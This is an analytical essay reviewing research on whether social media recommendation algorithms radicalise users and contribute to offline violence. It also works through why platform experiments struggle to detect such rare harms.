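*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in the second half of 2020 and what the site recommended to them. Only 6% watched any video from a channel that experts had classed as extremist, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on those channels. Most of this audience had sought the channels out. About 85% of views came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel, and nearly half of all visits to these videos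 came from outside YouTube.

The viewers' attitudes also came before the viewing that the study recorded. Many participants had answered questions about women in a 2018 survey. The researchers' model predicts that someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch extremist channels for five seconds a week, and someone with the highest score for 51 minutes.

Chen and colleagues counted a "rabbit hole" each time somebody followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel while not subscribed to any channel of that type. These made up 0.01% of all video visits and involved 3% of participants. Only 1% of participants reached an extremist channel this way.

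If the one per cent rate held across YouTube's more than 250 million active users in the United States, it would mean about 2.5 million people in roughly five months. Most of them presumably watched one unpleasant video and forgot about it. But the definition leaves out anyone whom recommendations drew in further after they had subscribed, and Chen and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. When people were watching an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it led to another one.

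Chen's data can't show what the same people would have watched without recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to fill that gap with automated accounts. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many who watched far-right channels. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of a person's history, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The others followed recommendations, always taking either the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers defined

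preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommendation-following bot watched

A positive difference means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied on its own. The difference was positive on average under all three rules, and largest for people who watched the most far-right material. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

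This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommender, after 2019, did not lead passive viewers to more extreme videos, but it is weaker evidence about active viewers. Suppose the sidebar offers 30 videos, three of them extreme, and a viewer always picks one of those three. A bot that picks at random will see far less extreme material than he does, and the formula will attribute the difference to his preference, even though he may have found every one of those videos in the sidebar.

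The bots also have no beliefs to change. Each starts with its human counterpart's existing history, so if recommendations shaped that person's tastes a year earlier, the formula counts that effect as part of preference. The theory of preference shifts is about this kind of slow change.

### Experiments on people's views

Liu and colleagues measured attitudes directly. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more. After each video, a "slanted" system offered three videos from the same side of the argument and one from the other, while a "balanced" system offered two of each. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, and moderates began with one picked at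 random.

The slanted system changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Conservatives, for example, chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often under the slanted system than under the balanced one. Nearly all the effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions, in one of the three experiments, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos on the minimum wage, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than sequences that didn't.

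People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, much longer than in most persuasion experiments but far less than regular viewers spend on YouTube over a year. Liu and colleagues also kept to milder topics, avoiding subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, so they did not test the most worrying material. They say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure, or on a small and highly susceptible group.

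Evidence from X suggests that feed ranking can affect people's views, at least a little. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 users in February 2023. They asked each person about the first ten posts the ranking algorithm had picked for them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed, mixed together. The algorithm's picks were more partisan than the recent posts and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers also said the picks made them feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

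Users rated the political posts that the algorithm chose lower than those in the chronological feed. But when Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by what each user said they wanted to see, hostility fell mainly because posts attacking the user's own side disappeared. Posts attacking the other side were about as common as before. Giving users what they say they want would therefore do little for the people those posts attack.

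Those reactions were to single posts, and may have faded within the hour. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured longer-lasting effects. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and paid them to stay on it. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For instance, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Dislike of the other party didn't change.

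Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. This may be explained by the fact that people who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing even in a chronological feed. It could also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. If the algorithm has most of its effect early, an experiment that removes it later will miss that effect.

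Another explanation is that people who were already using the chronological feed may be easier to influence than other users. Only 24% of participants were using it beforehand, and most had presumably chosen it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, but not for personality. The change was also a shift to the right within ordinary politics, on matters such as inflation and crime, which is not the same as becoming more extreme. Nothing in the experiment suggests that people came to accept violence.

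### Pipeline or demand?

Ledwich thinks viewer demand explains most of this. He accepts that YouTube might produce more radicals than a site with no recommendations, if some users click on radical videos whenever they appear. But he would call that user demand, as distinct from an algorithm manipulating people who had no interest in such videos. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has objected more broadly that the evidence of harm from recommender systems is weak.

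Studies of YouTube after 2019 mostly support this objection. A small group of people with hostile attitudes watches most of the extremist material, and they reach much of it through subscriptions and outside links. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also note that closing Parler, a right-wing social network, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content its users consumed, because they found it elsewhere. The objection looks right as a response to the claim that YouTube was radicalising its users en masse.

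But earlier recommendations may have created some of that demand. Chen and colleagues reasonably treat a subscription as a sign that the viewer wanted the channel, but the viewer may have first found it through a sidebar recommendation in 2017. The experiment on X suggests how this can happen. The algorithm introduces a user to an account, the user follows it, and seeing its posts then looks like the user's own choice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may already have radicalised the susceptible people before the study began.

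Recommendations can also influence which videos creators make. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* treats extremism as the product of what viewers consume and what creators make, both in response to the platform's incentives. If angry videos reach more people, creators have a reason to make more of them, and even a viewer who ignores every recommendation has an angrier selection to choose from. An experiment that assigns individuals to different feeds can't detect this effect, because both groups choose from the same pool of videos.

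The disagreement matters a good deal for deciding how much blame a platform deserves, but less to somebody whom a radicalised viewer goes on to hurt. For that person, the relevant comparison is between what the viewer became and what he would have become without the recommendations. A recommender that only satisfies existing demand can still make a difference if it supplies, in one evening, the material for an interest that would otherwise have faded.

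### Effects too rare to show in an average

A few people's attitudes may change a great deal even if the average effect is close to zero. Suppose that slanted recommendations have no effect on 9,999 viewers out of 10,000 but move the remaining one by 0.5 on the scale that Liu and colleagues used, which is half its length. The average shift is then 0.00005, at least 400 times smaller than the shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 that their first three experiments could reliably detect. All four experiments together would include, on average, fewer than one such person, although there would be 25,000 among YouTube's 250 million American users.

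This arithmetic doesn't show that such people exist, and people could use it to defend almost any claim about hidden harm. But it means the experiments are strong evidence against mass radicalisation and almost no evidence against rare radicalisation, which is the kind that could lead someone to kill.

To find a rare effect, researchers need either a very large sample or a way to identify susceptible people beforehand. Chen and colleagues recruited extra participants with high scores for resentment, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues selected heavy viewers of far-right channels. Both groups learned more about the extreme audience than they would have from a random sample of the same size. However, Chen and colleagues did not vary anybody's recommendations, and the bot study had only 17 histories in its most far-right group. The comment study covered millions of people and could easily contain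 thousands of rare conversions, but their cause can't be determined because the study had no control group.

A randomised experiment on a rare outcome needs far more people than academics can recruit. Suppose one person in 10,000 would join an extremist group in a given period without recommendations, and that recommendations double the rate. An experiment would need about 235,000 people in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Liu and colleagues struggled to recruit a few thousand people to watch videos for half an hour.

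Facebook and YouTube could run such a test on a small fraction of their users. For a year, they could withhold recommendations of extremist groups or channels from half a million randomly chosen people and count how many joined or subscribed anyway. The result would show how much of the 64% in Facebook's presentation was due to its own tools. The test would not measure what those people came to believe or what they did outside the app.

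## Does what people see online lead to violence against others?

A person can become more dangerous without changing his beliefs. Someone who already hates refugees may attack a hostel because his feed was full of stories about them that week, or because he has met two people online who are willing to join him. Experiments that only measure attitudes would miss both effects. Several economists have therefore looked for an effect in crime records, comparing places where access to social media differed for reasons that had little to do with hatred.

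### When Facebook went down in Germany

More than 1.3 million refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them rose sharply. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) studied whether Facebook contributed. They counted how many people in each municipality followed the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party, and tracked how much people posted about refugees on that page. When such posts surged, attacks rose more in municipalities with many followers than in similar ones with fewer.

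That pattern could simply mean that tense towns produce both angry posts and attacks. Müller and Schwarz tested this with outages of Facebook and of the internet. In outline, their model is

attacks = a × (followers × posts) + b × (followers × posts × outage) + other factors

where "outage" is 1 when people can't get online and 0 otherwise. The coefficient a measures how much more a surge of posts matters in places with many followers, and b measures how much an outage changes that. If the posts were only a symptom of local tension, an outage would make no difference and b would be zero. In fact b cancelled out a, so a surge of posts no longer predicted attacks when people were offline. Posts about other subjects had no such link with attacks, and the link was weaker when other news was distracting people.

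In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) report that in the earlier study, the probability of an attack in a given week was 10% higher where AfD followers per head were one standard deviation higher. Their own data contain 10,080 incidents between 2016 and 2020 in about 4,500 municipalities, or roughly one per municipality every two years. At that rate, a 10% increase would raise the weekly risk in an average town from about 1% to 1.1%.

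The main weakness is that outages are short and rare, so the estimate of b depends on relatively few attacks. An outage also cuts off private messages, event pages and everything else online, so researchers can't tell which part of Facebook mattered. But attacks follow a surge of posts quickly, so the posts were probably prompting people who were already hostile rather than slowly converting others.

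### Twitter in America and VK in Russia

Twitter first became popular at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, in March 2007. Some American counties happened to have more residents who joined there, and Twitter spread further in those counties. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) used this head start to estimate Twitter's effect on hate crime. Counties with higher Twitter use had a sizeable increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries, in which Donald Trump won the Republican nomination.

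His tweets about Muslims also predicted more hate crimes over the following days. But they predicted more mentions of Muslims on cable news too, so television may have influenced some of the attackers. Counties whose residents travel to a technology and music festival are also unusual. A permanent difference between counties can't explain a gap that opened in 2016, but something else about these places might have begun to matter then. American hate-crime statistics also depend on which police forces choose to report.

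Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues used a similar accident in Russia. The founder of VK, the country's largest social network, was a student in St Petersburg, and his fellow students were among the first users. Cities that had sent more students to his university around the time he studied there therefore got VK earlier. Cities where more people used VK had more ethnic hate crimes, but only if nationalist feeling there was already strong. A survey experiment suggested that social media had also made young and less educated people more xenophobic, though no more willing to say so openly.

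This study has much the same weakness as the Twitter study, because a city that sends many students to a leading university may differ from its neighbours in other ways. If the result is right, VK did most of its damage in cities where hatred already existed. An average across all Russian cities would have shown a much smaller effect.

### Germany's law against hate speech

A later German law allowed a test in the opposite direction. The Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, became law in October 2017. From January 2018, large platforms faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly. Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared the same places and users before and after the law.

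Tweets about refugees became milder after the law. Toxicity fell by 19% of the earlier average among users who had previously posted the most toxic tweets, and by about 5% among AfD followers. Municipalities with one standard deviation more AfD followers per head had 1% fewer offline anti-refugee incidents after the law, relative to other municipalities. Before the law, incidents had followed similar trends in both groups of municipalities.

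The 1% figure may be too low. The researchers transformed the number of incidents with a function that behaves like a logarithm for large counts but is defined at zero, and obtained a coefficient of −0.009. This corresponds to a fall of roughly 1% only when counts are large, but most municipalities had no incidents in most quarters. The coefficient is a fall of about 7.5% relative to the transformed count's average before the law, which was 0.12.

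Other events could also have reduced the attacks. The refugee crisis was over, and a federal election had just taken place. Jiménez Durán and colleagues respond that arrivals had slowed in March 2016, well before attacks declined. They also found that, after controlling for AfD followers on Facebook, incidents rose after the law in municipalities with more AfD voters. Anything that calmed the far right in general should have reduced attacks there too. This response is fairly strong, but it depends on separating the effect of voters from that of followers, who often live in the same towns.

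As a further check, they compared Germany with a weighted combination of other countries that had matched its hate crime record before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than this comparison predicted. That number covers all hate crimes, and it is less certain than the local estimates because it is based on one country and on official counts that police forces compile differently.

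The reduction was twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators as for those with one. Surveys that followed the same people over time found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. It seems the law made attacks harder to organise without making people less hostile. The Russian study is consistent with this, since VK's effect was also stronger for crimes with several perpetrators.

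If people commit more violence because they meet accomplices online, then a recommender's suggestions of groups and friends may do as much harm as the order of posts in a feed. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) propose that language models could "soften" hateful posts, which would distort debate less than removing them. That might help if the wording provokes people, but a politely worded post can still invite people to a riot.

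The law also seems to have attracted users. The number of people using the four platforms it covered rose by about 8%, relative to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia and to the same sites abroad. This seems to conflict with the browser experiments in which people spent less time on Facebook when an extension hid toxic posts. Jiménez Durán and colleagues suggest that hostility can hold the attention of existing users while making the platform less attractive to join. Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia are odd comparisons for a social network, and a count of visitors does not measure how many come back. Still, there is no sign here that the platforms lost users by removing hate speech, although removing it did cost them money because people have to review the reports.

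### The Christchurch inquiry

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. A Royal Commission of Inquiry examined thousands of pages of evidence and interviewed the attacker, his family and his associates. In 2020 it concluded that extremist material online, including on YouTube, had plausibly contributed to the attack. It put more emphasis on his personality, his political views and his isolation, and on the AU$457,000 from his father that allowed him to live without working. The commissioners found no evidence that anyone had encouraged him personally.

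He told them that he rarely commented on far-right sites and that YouTube was a far more significant source of information and inspiration. The Royal Commission of Inquiry had "distinct reservations" about parts of his testimony, but accepted this claim because the records it had seen also pointed to heavier use of YouTube. It acknowledged that he had done much more online than it could reconstruct.

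This finding mattered to anyone worried about recommender systems, because YouTube picks videos for each viewer, but the finding now looks doubtful. Researchers searched 4chan, an anonymous message board, for posts that matched his travels, personal details and habitual grammatical errors. They reported in The Conversation that he had called for mass violence there as early as 2015. In 2018, when other users urged him to act against mosques in New Zealand's South Island, he replied that he had a plan.

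Two members of the team, Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski, then compared hundreds of his posts with his manifesto and his statements to the commission. They concluded that he had lied about his use of extremist forums and much else, according to the University of Auckland's *Christchurch terrorist's propaganda exposed* (2025). According to the university's *Christchurch terror attack* (2026), their book *He Told Us* describes 400 previously unknown posts over five years, in which they trace how he became more militant.

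4chan has no personalised recommendations. Everyone who opens a board sees the same threads, and new replies push a thread back up the page. If the researchers have identified the right man, much of his radicalisation took place on a site without the kind of algorithm that people usually blame. The identification is indirect, although the researchers left out posts that matched on only one or two points. The posts also can't show what YouTube recommended to him or how he first came across 4chan. By his own account, he did use YouTube tutorials to modify his guns.

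### The Buffalo inquiry

The man who attacked the supermarket in Buffalo three years later left far more writing behind. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US military academy, describes a 180-page manifesto and a 673-page diary or chat log from the messaging service Discord. GNET (2022), a research network on extremism and technology, quotes him as writing in the diary that his beliefs began when he started using 4chan a few months into the pandemic. He was interested in weapons and used a board about them, then drifted to the site's politics board. Reddit and other platforms played a smaller part.

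A report published by New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, in October 2022 concluded that fringe platforms such as 4chan had radicalised the Buffalo attacker. According to ASIS International's *New York Mass Shooter Followed Footsteps of Previous Attackers Online, Investigation Finds*, the report found that his manifesto overlapped with the Christchurch one by 63%, with 23% of its text copied word for word. The report mainly criticised sites that barely moderate what people post, and live-streaming, which the attacker used to broadcast the shooting. The lawsuits that followed also blame recommendation algorithms.

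The Buffalo attacker's copying from the Christchurch manifesto is the strongest evidence of influence in either case, because it proves that he had studied the earlier attacker's text and wanted to follow him. Such harm can also take years to appear. The manifesto went online three years before the Buffalo killings, so no platform's test of a few weeks or months would have connected the two.

Some specialists thought the report looked too narrowly at the internet. In Michigan Public's *Online platforms radicalized the Buffalo mass shooting suspect, a new report says* (2022), Humera Khan, who runs a think tank on preventing violent extremism, said that people's offline behaviour also changes, whatever happens online. Peterka-Benton, in a case study of the Buffalo attacker, notes that earlier research has usually found offline contact with extremists to be necessary too. The attacker claimed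 in his manifesto that he was radicalised entirely online. That may be true, but he wrote the manifesto for an audience, as the Christchurch attacker had.

### What the history of one attacker can show

An inquiry can find out what an attacker read, in what order, and what he copied. It can also correct the record, as happened with the 4chan posts. But it can't show how often people see the same material and harm no one, because it starts with someone who killed.

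To judge whether a site is even associated with violence, one would compare attackers with similar people who never attacked anyone:

odds ratio = (odds that an attacker used the site) ÷ (odds that a similar non-attacker used it)

Suppose 90% of attackers used a certain message board, as did 30% of comparable young men. The odds of use would be 9 for attackers and about 0.43 for the comparison group, a ratio of about 21. If 90% of the comparison group used the board too, the ratio would be 1, and use of the board wouldn't distinguish attackers from other young men. Inquiries provide information only about the attackers' odds. Even a ratio of 21 wouldn't prove that the board caused the violence, since people who are drawn to violence may seek it out.

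For a victim, the relevant comparison is with what the same man would have done if he had seen something else, which is even harder to establish. The Christchurch commissioners could reasonably say that online material "may have contributed", but they could not say how likely the attack would have been without it.

### Myanmar

In Myanmar, critics accuse Facebook of contributing to violence on a much larger scale. From August 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh and killed thousands. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where Facebook was the internet for most users. They described the company's response as slow and ineffective, and called for a thorough, independent examination of the extent to which posts had led to violence.

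In November 2018, after commissioning an outside assessment, Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite offline violence. That admission concerned moderation, but Amnesty International alleged in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had also actively spread anti-Rohingya content. Amnesty drew on testimony and leaked internal documents, some of which showed employees blaming recommendations and engagement-based ranking for helping hate speech to flourish.

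Those documents make the allegation credible, but they describe the platform in general and don't measure what the algorithm showed to people in Myanmar who then took part in violence. Soldiers also did much of the killing, in an organised campaign, and nobody has established how much smaller the campaign would have been if Facebook had ranked posts differently.

### From access to ranking

None of the natural experiments isolates the effect of a ranking algorithm. An outage removes the whole platform, and the Twitter and VK studies compare places with more and fewer users. People can spread rumours and find accomplices even on a network that shows posts in chronological order. The German law changed the content itself. Jiménez Durán and colleagues say that platforms may also have adjusted their algorithms to show Germans less hate, but that they cannot separate this from the removal of posts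 and users' own caution.

Studies of ranking have the opposite gap. Audits record what an algorithm recommends, and the experiments on X measured people's reactions and political views, but none of them tracked whether users later committed crimes. X's ranking favoured hostile posts, and more far-right followers meant more attacks in Germany, but these findings can't be combined to estimate how much violence ranking causes. They involve different kinds of exposure in different countries, and there is no known way to convert one into the other.

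A study that joined the two would need to change only the ranking. A platform could introduce a new ranking in some randomly chosen regions a year or two before the rest, keeping accounts, posts and moderation rules the same everywhere. It would have to randomise by region because accomplices influence each other and outside researchers can match a crime to a town much more easily than to an account. The study would also need a log of how much hateful material the feed and the group suggestions showed in each region. The record of attacks should be independent of the platform and include the number of perpetrators. For attacks on refugees in Germany, a non-profit organisation's list already gives the place and date of each incident, and Jiménez Durán and colleagues worked out the number of perpetrators from its descriptions.

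Past ranking changes could also provide evidence. Companies have made many of them, and if some reached one country or region before another, the difference in timing could serve as a natural experiment. Researchers would need the companies to disclose the dates and how each change affected the feed.

Existing estimates give a rough idea of what such a study might find. Suppose a new ranking reduced the anti-refugee posts that people see by a fifth, and the attacks caused by those posts fell in proportion. If exposure accounts for 10% of attacks, as the Facebook study suggests for a difference of one standard deviation, total attacks would fall by 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. The German law's effect was between 1% and 7.5%, depending on how one reads the coefficient. An effect of a few per cent is plausible, and a very large one would be surprising. Germany had 2,000 to 2,500 anti-refugee incidents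 a year in this period, from hostile demonstrations to assaults, so a 2% fall would mean 40 to 50 fewer. In a country with ten extremist killings a year, it would mean one fewer death every five years.

This estimate could be too high, because people who follow a far-right page may see its posts however the platform ranks them, or hear the same rumours in person. It could also be too low, because Facebook's recommendations helped extremist groups to recruit members, and an outage doesn't undo that. If a recommender does most of its harm by building up these groups over several years, the outage study's estimate would leave out most of that harm.

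## Could a platform's own experiments detect the harm?

Platforms can measure changes in how people use them very well. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a short-video app that showed randomly chosen users late-night videos of celebrities telling them to get some rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Viewers' reactions to the reminders had apparently indicated that they liked celebrity videos, and the recommender kept suggesting similar ones for weeks after the reminders stopped.

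Suppose one of those viewers fell asleep at the wheel the next morning and hit a cyclist. The platform would have a full record of the late-night viewing but none of the crash. The police and the hospital would have records of the crash, but they wouldn't know which version of the app the driver had.

Most tests are also short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last between three days and three months, and some social media platforms need less than a week. The effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size, but its direction is usually clear earlier. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. A company that only wants to know whether a change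 improves retention can therefore stop the test long before a viewer who is becoming more dangerous has hurt anyone.

### How many users a test would need

Even if a company had every crime record, it would need an enormous experiment. Suppose two groups of n users get different rankings for a year. Let p be the proportion of users who commit a certain offence in a year under the current ranking, and δ the proportional change that the new ranking causes. The group with the current ranking will commit about np offences, and the gap between the groups will be about npδ. Chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by √(2np). For an 80% probability of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to be about 2.8 times that size:

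npδ = 2.8 × √(2np), so n ≈ 15.7 / (pδ²)

This is an approximation for rare outcomes, and it works best when the change is small. The rates below are illustrative.

| What a user does | Yearly rate (p) | Change (δ) | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends someone a serious threat | 1 in 100 | 10% | 157,000 |
| Commits a violent hate offence | 4 in 100,000 | 10% | 39 million |
| Commits a violent hate offence | 4 in 100,000 | 1% | 3.9 billion |
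| Carries out a mass killing | 1 in 100 million | 50% | 6.3 billion |

If 60% of users return on a given day, a test needs about 105,000 users per group to detect a 1% change in that figure. To detect a 1% change in violent hate offences, it would need nearly everyone on Earth across the two groups.

The largest platforms could in principle detect a 10% change in these offences. The test would need two groups of 39 million users, which together make up almost a third of YouTube's American users. But the German evidence suggested that a change in ranking might alter attacks by only a few per cent, and detecting a 2% change would take about 980 million users per group. These figures also assume that the police identify every offender. If they identify one in four, the recorded rate falls to 1 in 100,000, and detecting a 10% change would take 157 million users per group. Doubling the length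 of the test would halve the number of users needed, provided that the company kept the two rankings different throughout.

Common harms are much easier to study. The platform's own logs record threats and abuse sent through it, and an experiment of ordinary size could show whether a new ranking makes users send more of them.

### Matching accounts to crime records

To count violent offences in each group, somebody would have to compare the identities of 78 million people with police files. The roughly 1,500 offenders in each group would be a tiny minority of the people whose data this exposed. Giving the files to the company would reveal which of its users had criminal records, and giving the company's logs to the police would reveal what millions of innocent people watch. Many accounts also have false names, so some violent crimes could be matched to the wrong person.

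An independent body could do the matching and publish only the two totals. *Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023), which calls for platforms to test their effects on public health, suggests useful safeguards. Raw data would stay on the company's systems, only evaluators could see it, and the public would get aggregate results. Crime records would need further protection, because under these rules the matching would happen on the company's own computers.

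Lubin and Gilbert would also protect any detailed figures with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Noise of a few units would hardly affect a comparison between 1,570 offences in one group and 1,413 in the other, but it would hide the difference between three killings and one.

### Why predicting individual attackers fails

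A platform might instead try to predict which users will become violent. Suppose 100 of its 100 million users will attack someone in the coming year, and it has a test that catches 99% of future attackers and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else. The test would flag 99 of the attackers and about 100,000 other people, so only about one in 1,000 flagged users would attack someone. Any real test would probably be far less accurate.

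For half of the people it flags to be real attackers, the platform would have to cut false alarms from one in 1,000 users to one in a million. It would have about 100 attackers a year to learn from, each with a different history.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the platform does with the list. Reporting 100,000 people to the police would be indefensible, but it might be reasonable to stop recommending extremist groups to them. Either way, the list wouldn't show how much harm the recommender causes, because even a perfect test would identify the same 100 attackers whether recommendations had influenced all of them or none.

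### When the test groups affect each other

An ordinary A/B test assumes that the version one user gets has no effect on anybody else. On a social platform this is often false, because people in one group share posts with people in the other.

Suppose a new ranking raises a user's hostility by d through their own feed, and by up to s through what their contacts pass on, in proportion to the share of those contacts who have the new ranking. In a test where half of everyone's contacts have it, hostility rises by d + s/2 in the treated group and by s/2 in the control group. The test measures the difference, d, but launching the ranking for everyone would raise hostility by d + s. If d = 2 and s = 3, the company would expect a rise of 2, but the actual rise would be 5.

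Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, measured the size of this error by running two simultaneous tests of the same changes, which were meant to encourage sharing (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*). The first test assigned individual users at random. Half of the shares between people in the test crossed from one group to the other, and sharing appeared to rise by 7.8%. The second test sorted about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters of people who interact with each other, and assigned whole clusters. About 90% of shares between people in the test then stayed within their group, and the measured rise was 26.6%. The measured gain in seven-day retention was also larger, at 0.13% instead of 0.05%. But across the app, more than half of all shares still went to someone in a different cluster.

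Spillover can completely hide harm to others. Suppose half of all users get a ranking that makes them send twice as much abuse, and they choose their targets without regard to which ranking those people get. Everyone then receives 50% more abuse, so a test that compares how much each group receives will find no difference. To detect the harm, it would have to compare how much each group sends. Companies don't always measure effects on people other than the user whose feed they changed. In the long-running tests of chronological feeds that platform staff described to Cunningham and colleagues, the companies had measured effects only on viewers, and not on the people who make posts or the viewers' contacts.

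*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an experiment on a power grid. If researchers raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations, the grid keeps working and they find no effect. If they raise demand at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the control substations, so the two groups again look alike.

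### Randomising whole regions

A company could avoid much of this, and the need to match accounts to crime records, by randomising whole regions instead of individual users. *Doctors' and Nurses' Social Media Ads Reduced Holiday Travel and COVID-19 infections* describes a precedent from the Covid-19 epidemic, a trial in 820 American counties in which Facebook adverts urged people to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas. The researchers sent the adverts to 75% of zip codes in some randomly chosen counties and to 25% in the others. In the days before each holiday, travel fell by about one percentage point more in the counties with more adverts. Infections, which the researchers tracked by zip code, also fell. People who stay at home protect others who may never have seen the advert, so the trial measured a benefit to third parties from what Facebook showed its users.

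Infections were very common that winter, so the trial was much easier than a trial on violence would be. A trial that randomises regions needs at least as many people as one that randomises individuals, and usually more, because crime rates differ between regions for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Suppose each region has a million users and 40 violent hate offences a year, and rates still vary by 20% between regions after researchers adjust for past crime. Detecting a 10% change would then take about 102 regions, or 102 million users, in each group. If the regions were otherwise identical, it would take 39 million users in each group.

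The regions would also have to record crimes in the same way, and the platform would have to keep their rankings different for years. Even then, the trial would miss most of the harm that comes through creators, because they make videos for the whole country.

### Holding users out for a year or more

Another option is to leave some users' ranking unchanged while changing everyone else's. Companies already do this with "holdout" groups. According to Cunningham and colleagues, tests that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one to two weeks, but teams measure the combined effect of their work over 6 to 12 months against a holdout group that gets none of the changes.

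In *Better Feeds*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that platforms should be required to run holdouts of at least 12 months, with a new group each year, and publish the results. The company would track how many people in each group still used the platform daily, survey users about their experiences, and measure broader effects such as well-being or conflict. An independent auditor would check that the company had maintained the holdout group's older feed, since a broken one would make the new feed look good by comparison.

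The main advantage of a holdout group for detecting harm is that it measures the combined effect of many small changes. If ten changes each raise violent offences by 1%, no feasible test will detect any one of them. Together they raise offences by about 10%, and detecting an effect ten times as large takes only a hundredth as many users. Since all other users can serve as the comparison, the holdout group would need only about 20 million people, which is still far more than a company would need to measure retention.

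A holdout only measures the effects of changes made after it starts. If the ranking was already harmful, both groups begin with that harm. The experiment on X suggested that an algorithm's effects can persist after it is turned off, so going back to an older ranking might not reveal the harm either.

*Better Feeds* also lets each platform define its own measures of broader effects. A company could follow the recommendation and report only on its users' well-being, so the rules would have to name harm to other people.

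### Measuring hostility instead of violence

Because violence is rare, researchers may want to measure something more common that leads to it, such as hostility to a group. Statisticians call such a substitute a surrogate, and using one can make an experiment far smaller.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of users are very hostile to a minority, and that 20 in 100,000 of them commit a violent hate offence each year, compared with 2 in 100,000 other users. The overall rate is then 3.8 in 100,000. If a new ranking raises the very hostile share to 11%, the predicted rate becomes 3.98, an increase of nearly 5%. Detecting that increase in crime records would take about 180 million users per group, whereas detecting the change in hostility would take about 15,000 survey answers per group.

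The prediction is valid only under certain conditions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out two of them, in addition to random assignment:

- **Surrogacy:** once researchers know a person's hostility and background, knowing which ranking that person had tells them nothing more about the chance of violence.
- **Comparability:** the link between hostility and violence is the same in the experiment as in the data from which researchers learned it.

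Surrogacy fails if the ranking can affect violence other than by changing people's hostility, for example by introducing hostile people to each other. A survey of hostility would also have missed the effect of the German law, which seems to have reduced attacks without changing attitudes.

It also fails if something unmeasured causes both hostility and violence. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) gives an example from streaming. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so a company that ignores free time will overestimate how much extra viewing improves retention. Similarly, isolation might make a man both hostile and violent. Reducing his hostility but not his isolation might then prevent less violence than we would expect from the survey data.

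In the worst case, the surrogate improves while the harm gets worse. A new ranking might make a million mildly hostile people slightly calmer and a hundred dangerous people much angrier. Average hostility would then fall even though violence rose.

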